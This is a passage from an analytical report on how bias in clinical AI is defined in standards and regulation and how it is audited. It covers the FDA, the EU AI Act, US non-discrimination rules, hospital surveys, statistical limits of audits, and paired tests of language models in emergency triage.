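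The definition also leaves open who should be compared with whom, which can determine whether treatment counts as different. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, give the example of MELD, a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant. It relies partly on creatinine, which is typically lower in women, so a version that applies the same standard to both sexes underestimates women's kidney problems and makes women less likely to get a transplant. That version treats a man and a woman with the same creatinine level alike, but it gives a woman a lower score than a man whose kidneys work as badly as hers.

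Special Publication 1270, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2022 for voluntary use, divides bias in AI into systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions; statistical and computational bias, which comes from unrepresentative data or faulty models; and human bias, which comes from the way people think. All three could affect a single sepsis alert. Some patients may have had worse access to care before they arrived, the model may fit them poorly, and a busy clinician may trust its score too much. Like Friedman and Nissenbaum's list of sources, the classification helps trace a fault but doesn't determine whether anyone was wronged.

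The US FDA's definition for medical devices is closer to statistical bias. Its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines AI bias as a tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way". The errors can affect everyone the device is meant for or only some of them, such as patients of one sex or those at hospitals with a particular scanner. A device that is wrong in the same way for every patient is therefore biased under the FDA's definition but not under the one used by ISO and IEC.

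In the draft, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", which compares groups with each other rather than with a true value. To control bias, it advises them to check whether their data are representative and to test performance in subgroups. It doesn't specify how similar the benefits have to be. The FDA's draft on pulse oximeters does set numerical limits, which is easier for a device whose readings researchers can check against a blood sample. AI devices do many different jobs, so a single limit would make little sense, but manufacturers still have to guess what a reviewer will accept.

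Some other recommendations in the draft also affect what a comparison between groups can show. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe any settings users can change, including alert thresholds, who may change them, and how this could affect decisions. A sepsis model might have nearly equal sensitivity in two groups at the threshold its developer tested but a large gap at the threshold a hospital prefers. The FDA also warns that it and AI developers use "validation" differently. Developers often mean the stage at which they tune a model, while the agency means objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. If a developer reports having validated a model for bias, readers could therefore misunderstand both "validated" and "bias".

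Like the pulse oximeter guidance, this document would not be binding even when final. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the biases it covers mainly by their consequences. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, which generally include medical devices with AI that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. A statistical bias that endangers every patient equally would be covered. The infection-rate estimate that mixes in a fixed 15% would probably need no attention unless somebody used it to make decisions,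 because a bias that harms nobody is not covered.

Article 10 also requires developers to set out their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, so the maker of a care-management score would have to state that it was using cost as a proxy for need. Subject to safeguards, developers may also process the sensitive data they need to compare groups, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a high-risk system.

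Article 10 is about data, so it fits faults in the data better than faults in a program's goal. The program that placed both mobile clinics in the town had complete and accurate data, but it disadvantaged the villagers because its goal was to minimise total travel. A developer could examine those data and find nothing to correct. Other articles of the Act, such as those on risk management, would be a better basis for a complaint about the goal.

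Article 10 doesn't yet bind the makers of AI medical devices. Under the Act as adopted, it applies to them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

### When a decision support tool discriminates

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, already prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the regulations under it. They cover hospitals, doctors' practices, nursing homes, health insurers and state Medicaid agencies, among others, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

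HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) added a section on algorithms, 45 CFR 92.210. HHS replaced the proposed version's term "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools", which includes tools that aren't automated, such as a paper flowchart. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists screening, risk prediction, diagnosis, treatment planning and the allocation of resources among the uses covered. The section also covers algorithms that insurers use to approve treatment in advance.

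The section has three parts:

- A covered organisation must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties have applied since May 2025. The section contains no fairness metric, and a group disparity isn't automatically a violation. What counts as reasonable presumably depends on the hospital and the tool, so a small rural hospital has some flexibility but can't be very sure what is required of it.

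One weakness of the duty to identify tools is that it depends on their inputs. A hospital using the 2009 kidney equation would have to examine it because race is one of its inputs. The care-management score did not use race, so a hospital would have had to examine it only if it used another protected trait, such as age or sex. The general ban on discrimination applies to every tool, but a hospital that follows only the duty to identify could miss the most harmful ones.

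In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down part of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit organisations that care for older people, the court vacated only the provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, and the rule's other prohibitions remain in force. HHS (2026) announced in June that the "core protections" were still in effect. Neither mentions section 92.210 by number, but its duties concerning decision support tools don't depend on the vacated provisions, so it appears to remain in force without protection based on gender identity.

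The meaning of "discriminate" is now less clear for race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Regulations under Title VI used to prohibit practices with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact) as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. The Justice Department removed the ban on effects from its own regulations in December 2025, arguing in the Federal Register (2025) that the ban was in tension with both the statute and the Constitution. HHS (2026) announced the same change to its Title VI regulations in July. That change took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

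Section 92.210 belongs to a different set of regulations, but section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds and enforcement methods from four older civil rights laws, of which Title VI covers race. A hospital accused of racial discrimination through an algorithm could therefore argue that only intentional discrimination counts. Its opponents could reply that HHS did not change the wording of section 92.210, and that a duty to look for a "risk of discrimination" in software makes little sense if only intentional discrimination counts. The July change doesn't directly affect complaints about sex, age or disability, because those grounds come from the other three laws.

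This dispute matters for the care-management score because the case against it rested on harm, not anyone's intentions. A legal test of purpose would look at how people made their decisions, much as the moral accounts based on disrespect do. The score could be morally biased because of its effects and still pass that test.

| Document | What it covers | What it calls for | Status in December 2026 |
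|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Any systematic difference in treatment | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 1270 | Systemic, statistical and human bias | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Systematic incorrect results, for all patients or some | Representative data and results by subgroup | Still a draft in October, and not binding when final |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Biases that threaten health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Examining data and taking measures against bias | Adopted, but not yet applicable to medical devices |
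| 45 CFR 92.210 | Discrimination on six grounds | Reasonable efforts to identify certain tools and reduce risk | Apparently in force, with the meaning of racial discrimination in doubt |

### One model under two documents

A hypothetical device checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, taking the patient's age into account. Its manufacturer tests it on 2,000 people with pneumonia, half of them under 70 and half aged 70 or over, and compares it with radiologists working alone.

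| | Under 70 | 70 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found by radiologists | 840 | 800 |
| Cases found by the device | 910 | 880 |

The device misses 30 more cases in the older group. The manufacturer finds a clinical explanation. Older patients more often have scars from earlier lung disease, which can hide pneumonia on an X-ray. Among patients without scars, the device works equally well at any age.

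The manufacturer could satisfy the FDA's draft guidance on this point. It has tested the device on both groups, it can explain the gap, and it can put the figures in the instructions for users. The benefits are also similar, since the device finds 70 more cases than the radiologists in the younger group and 80 more in the older one. The draft doesn't require a device to be free of errors, though someone could still say this one is systematically wrong about scarred lungs.

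Section 92.210 also applies to a hospital that buys the device. Because age is an input, the hospital has to identify the tool and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of age discrimination. It could ask a second radiologist to check older patients' X-rays when the device finds nothing. It could also lower the alert threshold for older patients, which would catch more cases but raise more false alarms among them. Or it could decide that the device already helps older patients more than any available alternative, and record its reasons. The rule doesn't specify which of these would be enough. The manufacturer's clinical explanation for the gap doesn't show that the hospital has done enough, because the hospital may be able to reduce the gap whatever its cause.

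Suppose the manufacturer removes age from the inputs and the gap grows from 30 cases to 60. Older patients are now worse off than before, but if the device uses no other protected trait, the hospital no longer has a specific duty to identify the device. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital has less reason to check the device.

The two documents can also differ in the other direction. A device might miss a fifth of pneumonia cases in every group because its developers trained it on images from an unusually sharp scanner. These systematic errors make it biased by the FDA's definition, but a discrimination complaint would be hard to bring because the error rate is the same in every group.

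### How practitioners use the word

The people who build, buy and regulate these systems don't share a definition either. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 72 people who work with or on healthcare AI, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, ten developers and seven entrepreneurs. Aquino and colleagues themselves define algorithmic bias as systematic errors that unfairly advantage or disadvantage some people, which combines a statistical requirement with a moral one.

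Most of the interviewees took what the paper calls a bias-critical view, that bias in healthcare AI is a real problem that can endanger patients or worsen health inequity. Clinicians and regulators made up most of this group. One regulatory expert described an algorithm that was more likely to mislabel high-risk Black Americans as low-risk. The expert presented this difference in sensitivity as a harm.

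A few took a bias-denial view. Some thought that bias occurs in other industries but not in medicine, or in the United States but not in Australia. Others argued that medical images are objective and that human bodies are the same on the inside. One clinician said, "a rib fracture is a rib fracture". No regulatory or legal expert held this view.

The argument about images is partly about a different kind of bias. A scanner may well record a fracture equally accurately in everyone, in which case there is no measurement bias. But a model given accurate images can still read them less well for some patients if few of its training images came from people like them. Aquino and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier, trained mainly on light-skinned patients, whose diagnostic accuracy was roughly halved on the lesions of African American patients. This doesn't prove that a fracture detector has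 the same fault, since skin colour matters more in a photograph of skin than in a scan of a rib. But it does show that finding out requires testing the model, not just examining how the scanner works.

Another small group, drawn from all the professions, held the bias-apologist view. They accepted that AI can be biased but thought that this was no worse than the situation without AI, or that the benefits were greater. Several pointed out that doctors are biased too, and a screening manager added that the biases of an algorithm "are able to be measured". This is a fair point where a model does better than doctors for every group, as the imaginary retinopathy algorithm did in its first version. It is much weaker if some patients gain and others lose, because the model then has to be compared with doctors separately for each group.

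Some apologists also said the bias was unintentional and developers therefore had no duty to correct it. The lack of intent might answer a charge of disrespect, but not one based on harm. Aquino and colleagues draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argues that people can be responsible for correcting a prejudice even if they aren't to blame for absorbing it. Even interviewees who wanted something done disagreed about who should do it. One developer said the remedy was more representative data, and that getting it was a job "outside science and technology". Others thought everyone involved, including developers, shared the responsibility.

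The interviews can't show how common each view is. To hear a wide range of opinions, Aquino and colleagues recruited people through social media, newsletters and direct invitations, and they don't report how many people held each opinion. None of the regulators denied the problem, but they interviewed only 17 regulators.

A smaller study suggests that health workers may distinguish "biased" from "unfair". In *Algorithmic Bias from the Perspectives of Healthcare Professionals*, Xu and Babaian surveyed 19 employees of a Boston-area hospital in 2024, all taking a business course that covered machine learning. The employees rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

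| Statement, in summary | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An outcome biased against a social group is unfair to that group | 4.1 |
| Algorithms should exclude traits such as age, gender and race | 2.4 |
| Whether to use these traits depends on the problem | 4.4 |
| I would avoid an algorithm with biased outcomes | 3.3 |
| I would avoid an algorithm with unfair outcomes | 4.0 |

If the respondents had taken the two words to mean the same thing, the last two ratings should have been about equal. Perhaps they considered some biased outcomes harmless, or errors a clinician could correct. But with 19 respondents from one course, the difference could also be due to chance or the wording of the questions. Their opposition to excluding race, age and gender is clearer, and it puts them at odds with people who think a fair algorithm must ignore these traits.

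Xu and Babaian also interviewed eight health professionals, whose examples were even more varied. One worried about models tested on a population unlike the hospital's own. Another described a discharge-planning tool that took no account of patients' homes, so it could send someone back to a house with 30 steps up to the door. This would matter more in Massachusetts, with its old buildings, than in Florida. A third said an AI system that searched the medical literature might be biased because so many published papers are unreliable. All three concerns are reasonable, but the third is not about how a system treats different groups of patients.

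One interviewee expected clinicians to correct automatically for any bias they knew about. But doctors in the care-management programme undid little of the score's effect, though they may not have known about the problem. Even a doctor who knows that a score is too low for some patients needs to know by how much to correct it.

### Fairness as the absence of bias

Researchers are more uniform in practice, but their definition of bias is no clearer. Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 papers on fairness in clinical AI, selected from more than 11,000. Their glossary defines bias as a systematic partiality for or against people with certain attributes, which puts some of them at a disadvantage. It describes fairness in general as the opposite of bias and defines AI fairness as the "absence of AI bias".

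These definitions depend on each other, so neither provides a test. The word "partiality" suggests a moral fault, but one of the glossary's examples of AI bias is an oximeter algorithm that is less accurate on darker skin, which is a measured difference in error. Giovanola and Tiribelli also reject the glossary's equation of fairness with the absence of bias. Liu and colleagues could avoid this objection by counting a failure to give patients reasons as a bias, but then "AI bias" would include every kind of unfairness, and an engineer would learn very little from it about what to measure.

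In practice, researchers mostly measure disparities between groups. Of the 467 papers, 435 (93%) used a form of group fairness, and most of those compared a measure of performance, such as sensitivity, between groups. Only 20 papers looked at whether a system treated similar individuals alike or would have treated the same person differently as a member of another group. More than half of the papers considered race or ethnicity, and more than half considered sex or gender. Age featured in 30%, and other traits, such as income and language, featured less often. Two-thirds of the papers used only publicly available datasets.

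The review also found that researchers often took a difference in an algorithm's performance between subgroups as evidence of bias. Under the glossary's definition, they would also need to show that the difference disadvantaged somebody. In 200 of the papers, they identified bias but proposed no way to reduce it, and in many others the causes remained unclear. A hospital reading such a paper will usually learn that a model's performance differs between groups, but often little about why or how much harm this does.

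### What hospitals report

American hospitals are increasingly likely to report that they check for bias. The American Hospital Association asks them each year about the predictive models they use with their electronic records. Of the hospitals that answered, 66% used such models in 2023 and 71% did in 2024. The table shows how many of the hospitals using models had evaluated them with data from their own hospital or health system.

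| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that check any of their models for bias barely changed, but those that do are checking more of them. People who quote these results don't always make clear whether they mean hospitals that checked any models or only those that checked all or most. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, a summary of a study of the 2023 responses, reports that only 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias. That matches the share that evaluated all or most of their models. About half of the other 56% had checked some or a few, though a reader could easily conclude that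 they had checked none.

Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models, according to the University of Minnesota. In 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had checked all or most models for bias, compared with 31% of independent ones. Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive models at all. About a fifth of users that year didn't know whether their hospital had checked for bias. Only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 took part, and those that did may have been better organised than the rest. The published figures are weighted to allow for some of these differences.

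The survey didn't define bias. It gave one example, equal false positive rates for patients of different races or with different conditions, and let respondents decide what else counted. A hospital could answer yes after comparing false alarms by race, comparing missed cases by age, or checking that its patients resembled those in the developer's data. For the sepsis model tested in Boston, the first comparison would have shown more false alarms among white patients than among Black patients, and the second would have shown that the model missed a larger share of cases among young patients. The survey also didn't include questions about what the hospitals found or whether they changed anything as a result.

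## What an audit for bias can establish

An audit is a structured test of a system against stated criteria, and those criteria determine which faults the audit can find. A hospital might compare a model's errors between groups of patients, compare who gets care once staff are using the model, or change the sex or race in a case description and see whether the model's answer changes. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

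### What each test compares

To compare performance by group, auditors fix the version of the model and the alert threshold, then run the model on real patients, ideally without showing clinicians the results. They find out which patients had the condition, count the cases the model detected and missed in each group, and calculate the disparity between groups with a margin of error. Auditors can also check for statistical bias by testing the model's calibration in each group.

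The test assumes that the label is equally accurate in every group. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and a model flags 70 of them in each. Clinicians recognise 90 of the cases in the first group but only 60 in the second, where they overlook most of the less obvious ones. The model flagged 66 of the 90 recorded cases in the first group and 54 of the 60 in the second, so the audit would report sensitivities of 73% and 90%. The model would seem to work better for the group whose sepsis clinicians miss more often.

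Auditors can compare the share of patients in each group whom the hospital treated, called or enrolled, among patients with the same need. The measure of need has to be independent of the model, as the count of chronic conditions was in the study of the care-management score. Unlike a test of the model alone, this comparison can include the effect of clinicians' reactions. If staff ignore more alerts for one group, patients in that group will receive less care than other patients with the same scores.

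This test measures a difference in care between groups, but calling that difference morally biased also requires a premise about who ought to receive the care. The auditors also need to know how the hospital allocated care without the model, or they can't tell whether the model caused the difference.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical models before use, includes a check on whether a model's predictions follow an independent measure of need. The result is a diagnostic that can't fail a model by itself, which is understandable because measures of need are often disputed. But a model like the care-management score could then pass the formal tests, with its most serious fault appearing only in the diagnostic results.

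In a paired test, auditors make copies of a case description that differ in one detail, such as the patient's sex, and compare the model's answers. Since nothing else differs, a consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail. Auditors don't need to know the right answer, which makes the test easier to run, but without it they can't tell which of two different answers was wrong.

A paired test measures how outputs differ between otherwise identical patients. It is narrower than counterfactual fairness, because changing "Black" to "white" in a description leaves in place any effects race has had on the rest of the record. A paired test of race would therefore have found no disparity in the care-management score, which didn't use race as an input.

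| Test | Sense of bias it measures | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance by group | Group disparity in errors, and statistical bias if it checks calibration | The label is equally accurate in every group | Cases that clinicians never recorded |
| Who receives care | Group disparity in care | The measure of need is equally good in every group | Mistakes about individuals that cancel out within a group |
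| Paired cases | Group disparity in outputs for otherwise identical patients | The changed detail shouldn't affect the answer | Disadvantage that reaches the model through other details |

### How many patients a comparison needs

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition, so the number of ill patients in the smaller group usually limits what an audit can detect. Suppose a model catches 40 of 50 cases in a group, a sensitivity of 80%. The standard formula for the 95% margin of error is:

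1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11

The true sensitivity could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. If the model catches 850 of 1,000 cases in a larger group, the measured gap is 5 points. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about 16 points against the smaller group to 6 points in its favour, so the audit can't show whether the model is less sensitive for the smaller group.

Auditors would need about 1,090 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 80% and 75%. At the base rate in the Boston sepsis study, that means about 33,000 hospital stays per group, more than the whole study included.

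A clean result is hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit prints the same output whether the disparity is absent, the test looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. They looked for failures in their own audit using synthetic data, where they knew the cause of each disparity. One of its tools is meant to determine whether a disparity comes from proxies for group membership. It was right in all 144 controlled cases when they specified the correct proxy columns. When they specified the wrong columns, it detected none of the 48 cases in which the model relied on proxies, and it gave no warning.

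Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with small samples by allowing three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. On a national health survey of 4,096 people, their results were inconclusive. On 99,492 hospital records of patients with diabetes, the model clearly failed the comparison between subgroups. How often it gave a higher score to a patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't differed by 26 percentage points between subgroups. Reporting "inconclusive" is better than reporting a pass, because the hospital then knows that the question is still open.

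A statistically significant gap is also easy to over-interpret. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 1,000 synthetic patients. The gap in sensitivity between men and women was significant in one model, at 26 points, but not in the other, at 5.5 points. They concluded that their audit "distinguishes systematic discrimination from random variation".

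Statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In this dataset, the researchers had deliberately made men less likely to return to hospital than equally ill women, so a model that gave men lower scores was predicting the recorded outcome correctly. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on whether the men needed less care or needed it and didn't come back, which the simulation doesn't specify. The smaller gap isn't evidence of fairness, because the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

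### When a gap calls for action

Hospitals and developers still have to decide what to do about the gaps they find. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose a rule with four possible recommendations: correct the model, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing for now. The rule combines the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of cases in the smaller group.

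A rule based only on the size of the gap recommended correcting the model for 32 of 38 audits of standard test datasets. The new rule recommended this for only eight. For the other 24 of those 32, it recommended collecting more data in 20 and monitoring in four. Under the new rule, two audits with the same measured gap could get different recommendations if one had far fewer cases behind it.

Fan and Wang also ran simulations in which they knew the true gaps. Acting on the measured gap alone produced false alarms 37% of the time and missed 16% of the gaps that mattered. The new rule reduced these figures to 4% and 5%. It did worse when important gaps were very rare, because it then delayed action too long while evidence was gathered.

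The rule discourages treating every measured difference as a finding, but someone has to decide how large a gap matters and how much worse it is to miss a real gap than to correct one that isn't there. Fan and Wang accept that these are value judgements. They also compare recommendations with a reference based on whether the advice stays the same when they resample the data, but they warn that stable advice isn't necessarily morally correct.

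Waiting for more data also has a downside, which usually falls more heavily on small groups. With a large group, the interval around a gap soon narrows, while the same gap in a small group may stay uncertain for years. If the hospital keeps using the model in the meantime, patients in the small group bear the risk that the gap is real. Fan and Wang suggest pooling data between institutions, sampling more patients from small groups, or acting as a precaution when the possible harm is severe. Precaution means acting without requiring strong evidence, which seems right when a fault is dangerous.

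### The same model under different numerical settings

An audit result can also depend on the numerical settings used to run the model. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and companies often use fewer digits for large models to save memory and time. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) varied the numerical settings while keeping the model, records, threshold and audit code the same. Their tasks included predicting hospital readmission.

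Changing only the arithmetic had little effect. For one small language model, it changed about 40 of 204,204 decisions on each of two processors, all close to the threshold. No audit verdict changed under the planned tests. With the records weighted to represent the population, however, one gap moved from 4.999 percentage points to 5.01, just over the audit's limit of 5.

The lower-precision set-ups that companies use had larger effects. One changed about 4% of the small model's readmission decisions, although that model was barely better than chance at predicting readmission. In the clearest example, a larger model classified 20,000 people as employed or not. At the usual 32-bit precision, it selected 45% of people, and the selection rates for men and women differed by 5.7 points, so it failed. At 8-bit precision, it selected 54%, and the difference was 4.2 points, so it passed. It also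 went from failing to passing on equalized odds.

This doesn't mean the 8-bit version was fairer. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed that test again, with a gap of 5.4 points in selection rates. The original result was also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 5.7-point gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0. Sampling error had already left open every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the planned thresholds. A hospital that reported the interval would have known, without rerunning the model, that the verdict might change.

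Numerical settings therefore seem a smaller worry than sample size, but auditors can control them more easily. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable settings before the test, run the model at least twice under each, and report the range of results. At a minimum, a hospital should test the version it will use.

### Language models in emergency triage

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are well suited to paired tests because they take ordinary text as input. Researchers have mostly used emergency cases, where a small change in an answer can affect how long a patient waits.

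Omar and colleagues published a test of this kind in Nature Medicine in 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic details, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six or seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

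The test covered single answers to written cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the team planned to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals next. Until researchers do that, nobody can say how many of these differences would remain after a clinician reviewed the answers.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) looked at gender in more detail. Nurses in many American emergency departments sort patients on the Emergency Severity Index, from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews took cases from a Boston hospital's records and made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five language models assigned a level to each version. In a second condition, the researchers removed the name, age and gender.

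| Model | Pairs with different levels | Less urgent for the woman, per pair less urgent for the man | Pairs with different levels after removing name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Nemotron looks by far the most biased in the first column of figures, but the last column makes this doubtful. Without the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be identical. Nemotron still gave them different levels 63.5% of the time, so most of its changes were probably random. Young and Matthews measured randomness directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer in two of 499 cases when they ran the same text twice.

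The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their frequency. With the details included, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. With the details removed, it changed its answer about as often but no longer favoured either sex. Replacing a patient's name with another of the same gender and race changed nearly as many of its answers as changing the gender did, but only changing the gender led it to rate women consistently less urgent.

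Of the five models, DeepSeek had the strongest tendency to rate women as less urgent, but a hospital that checked its calibration would not have found this. Among patients DeepSeek had put at the same urgency level, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, which tied for the smallest difference among the models.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found a similar conflict between accuracy and equal treatment. They tested teams of language models, because some developers hope that several copies of a model will correct each other's mistakes by discussing a case. They took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race. They put each of five models in four kinds of team, which differed in which members could read which answers, and ran every combination three times.

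Before any discussion, changing the patient's race from white to Black changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of answers, depending on the model. When the level changed, the Black patient was usually rated more urgent, by margins ranging from 63 against 26 to 99 against 11. After discussion, the final decisions were still more urgent on average for Black patients in all 20 combinations of model and team. The effect was modest, equivalent to moving between one case in 50 and one in 14 up by a level.

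The teams were almost equally accurate for both races. Their average error, measured against the level in the hospital's records, differed by less than 0.05 of a level between the Black and white versions. Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems would count as unbiased under a fairness criterion based on accuracy, even though they allocate care unequally.

For example, suppose the correct level is 3 in two cases. The model gives the white versions levels 3 and 4, and the Black versions levels 2 and 3. It is off by one level once for each race, so its average error is the same for both, but it rates the Black patient as more urgent in both cases.

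Removing race before any model saw the case eliminated the gap and had little effect on accuracy. Removing it only from what the model that wrote the final decision read, or telling that model to be fair, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the other models' recommendations already contained the difference. Asking every model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem, because none of the 1,983 explanations from cases in which the two versions ended at different levels mentioned race.

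Wang and colleagues also found that in one kind of team, a difference in imaging that favoured men appeared during the discussion and disappeared by the final decision. They count this as bias that a test of the output would miss. The difference might matter if a clinician read the discussion, but if only the final decision affects care, it is hard to see which patient was worse off.

A paired test can't determine whether a model that shifts Black patients to more urgent levels corrects an injustice or creates one, because the test doesn't use a correct level for either version of a case. Young and Matthews cite a matched comparison in which American emergency departments gave Black patients less urgent levels and longer waits than white patients. If the nurses who set the recorded levels did the same, the upward shift could partly correct the error, and some people might welcome it for that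 reason. But the correction would be luck, since nobody chose the size of the shift or aimed it at the patients whom nurses had underrated. Wang and colleagues object that the shift makes care depend on who patients are and uses up limited emergency capacity.

These results may not hold for newer systems. The models in both 2026 studies were smaller or older than the strongest now available, and even these models' answers varied widely. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, also found that the differences depended on the model, the task and the patient characteristic. A hospital therefore can't rely on results from a model other than the one it uses.

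### When the answer should change

A difference between the answers in a paired test is evidence of a fault only if the changed detail shouldn't affect the answer, and in medicine it sometimes should. A woman of 25 with sudden pain low in the abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her, while a man with the same pain can't have one. A model that gave both patients the same advice would pass a paired test but could miss the emergency.

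Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases from their pairs because the complaints, such as a pregnancy or a testicular problem, were tied to one sex. Wang and colleagues also limited their test of sex to cases in which it shouldn't matter. These limits avoid mistaking appropriate use of a patient's sex for bias, but they also mean neither study shows whether the models take sex into account when they should.

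Less obvious cases require medical argument. Triage depends on both how likely a condition is and what happens if staff miss it. Heart attacks are less common in young women than in men of the same age, which could be a reason to rate a young woman's chest pain as less urgent. However, Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die in hospital as men of similar age. The lower base rate is therefore a weak justification for DeepSeek's results on chest pain.

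Ancestry can also matter. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people with recent African ancestry, so a doctor might reasonably consider it sooner when a Black patient has severe, unexplained bone pain. But "Black" is only a rough guide to ancestry, and the patient's own history or a blood test is better evidence of the disease. The same reasoning doesn't justify treating a Black patient's sprained ankle as more urgent than another patient's.

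An average difference between groups can also be real without justifying a recommendation, which has to fit the patient's complaint. Even if depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, someone with a broken wrist doesn't need a mental health assessment just because the notes describe them as LGBTQIA+.

Before auditors run the test, clinicians who haven't seen the model's answers could mark whether the answer should change within each pair, and in which direction. The audit would then count changes that have no medical reason and cases in which the model ignored a detail it should have used. Clinicians will sometimes disagree, and their judgements can reflect the same assumptions as the model's answers. Recording their reasons would at least let others challenge those judgements.

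Removing demographic details from every case avoids these judgements but can discard useful information. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing the name, age and gender made all five models agree less with the nurses' triage levels. Age is relevant to triage, so its removal may explain part of the drop in agreement.

### Connecting the tests to ethics

Researchers have proposed several ways to decide in advance what a test should measure and why. JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness and Anti-Bias), a guideline that Melissa McCradden and colleagues published in 2023, covers the whole life cycle of a clinical model. It draws on medical ethics, research ethics, feminist philosophy of science and theories of justice.

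Under JustEFAB, developers and clinicians treat conflicts between values as design choices that they have to discuss and justify. For example, a team might have to decide whether to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases in a group that already gets worse care. The model then goes through a silent trial, in which it runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. Clinicians use the model only after this trial, in a study of its effects on care.

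It makes sense to run the silent trial first, because it can compare the model's performance by group without putting patients at risk. But nobody acts on the model's output during that trial, so only the later study can show how the model changes who receives care. JustEFAB is mainly a guide to making and justifying choices, so a hospital still has to decide how large a gap between groups it will tolerate.

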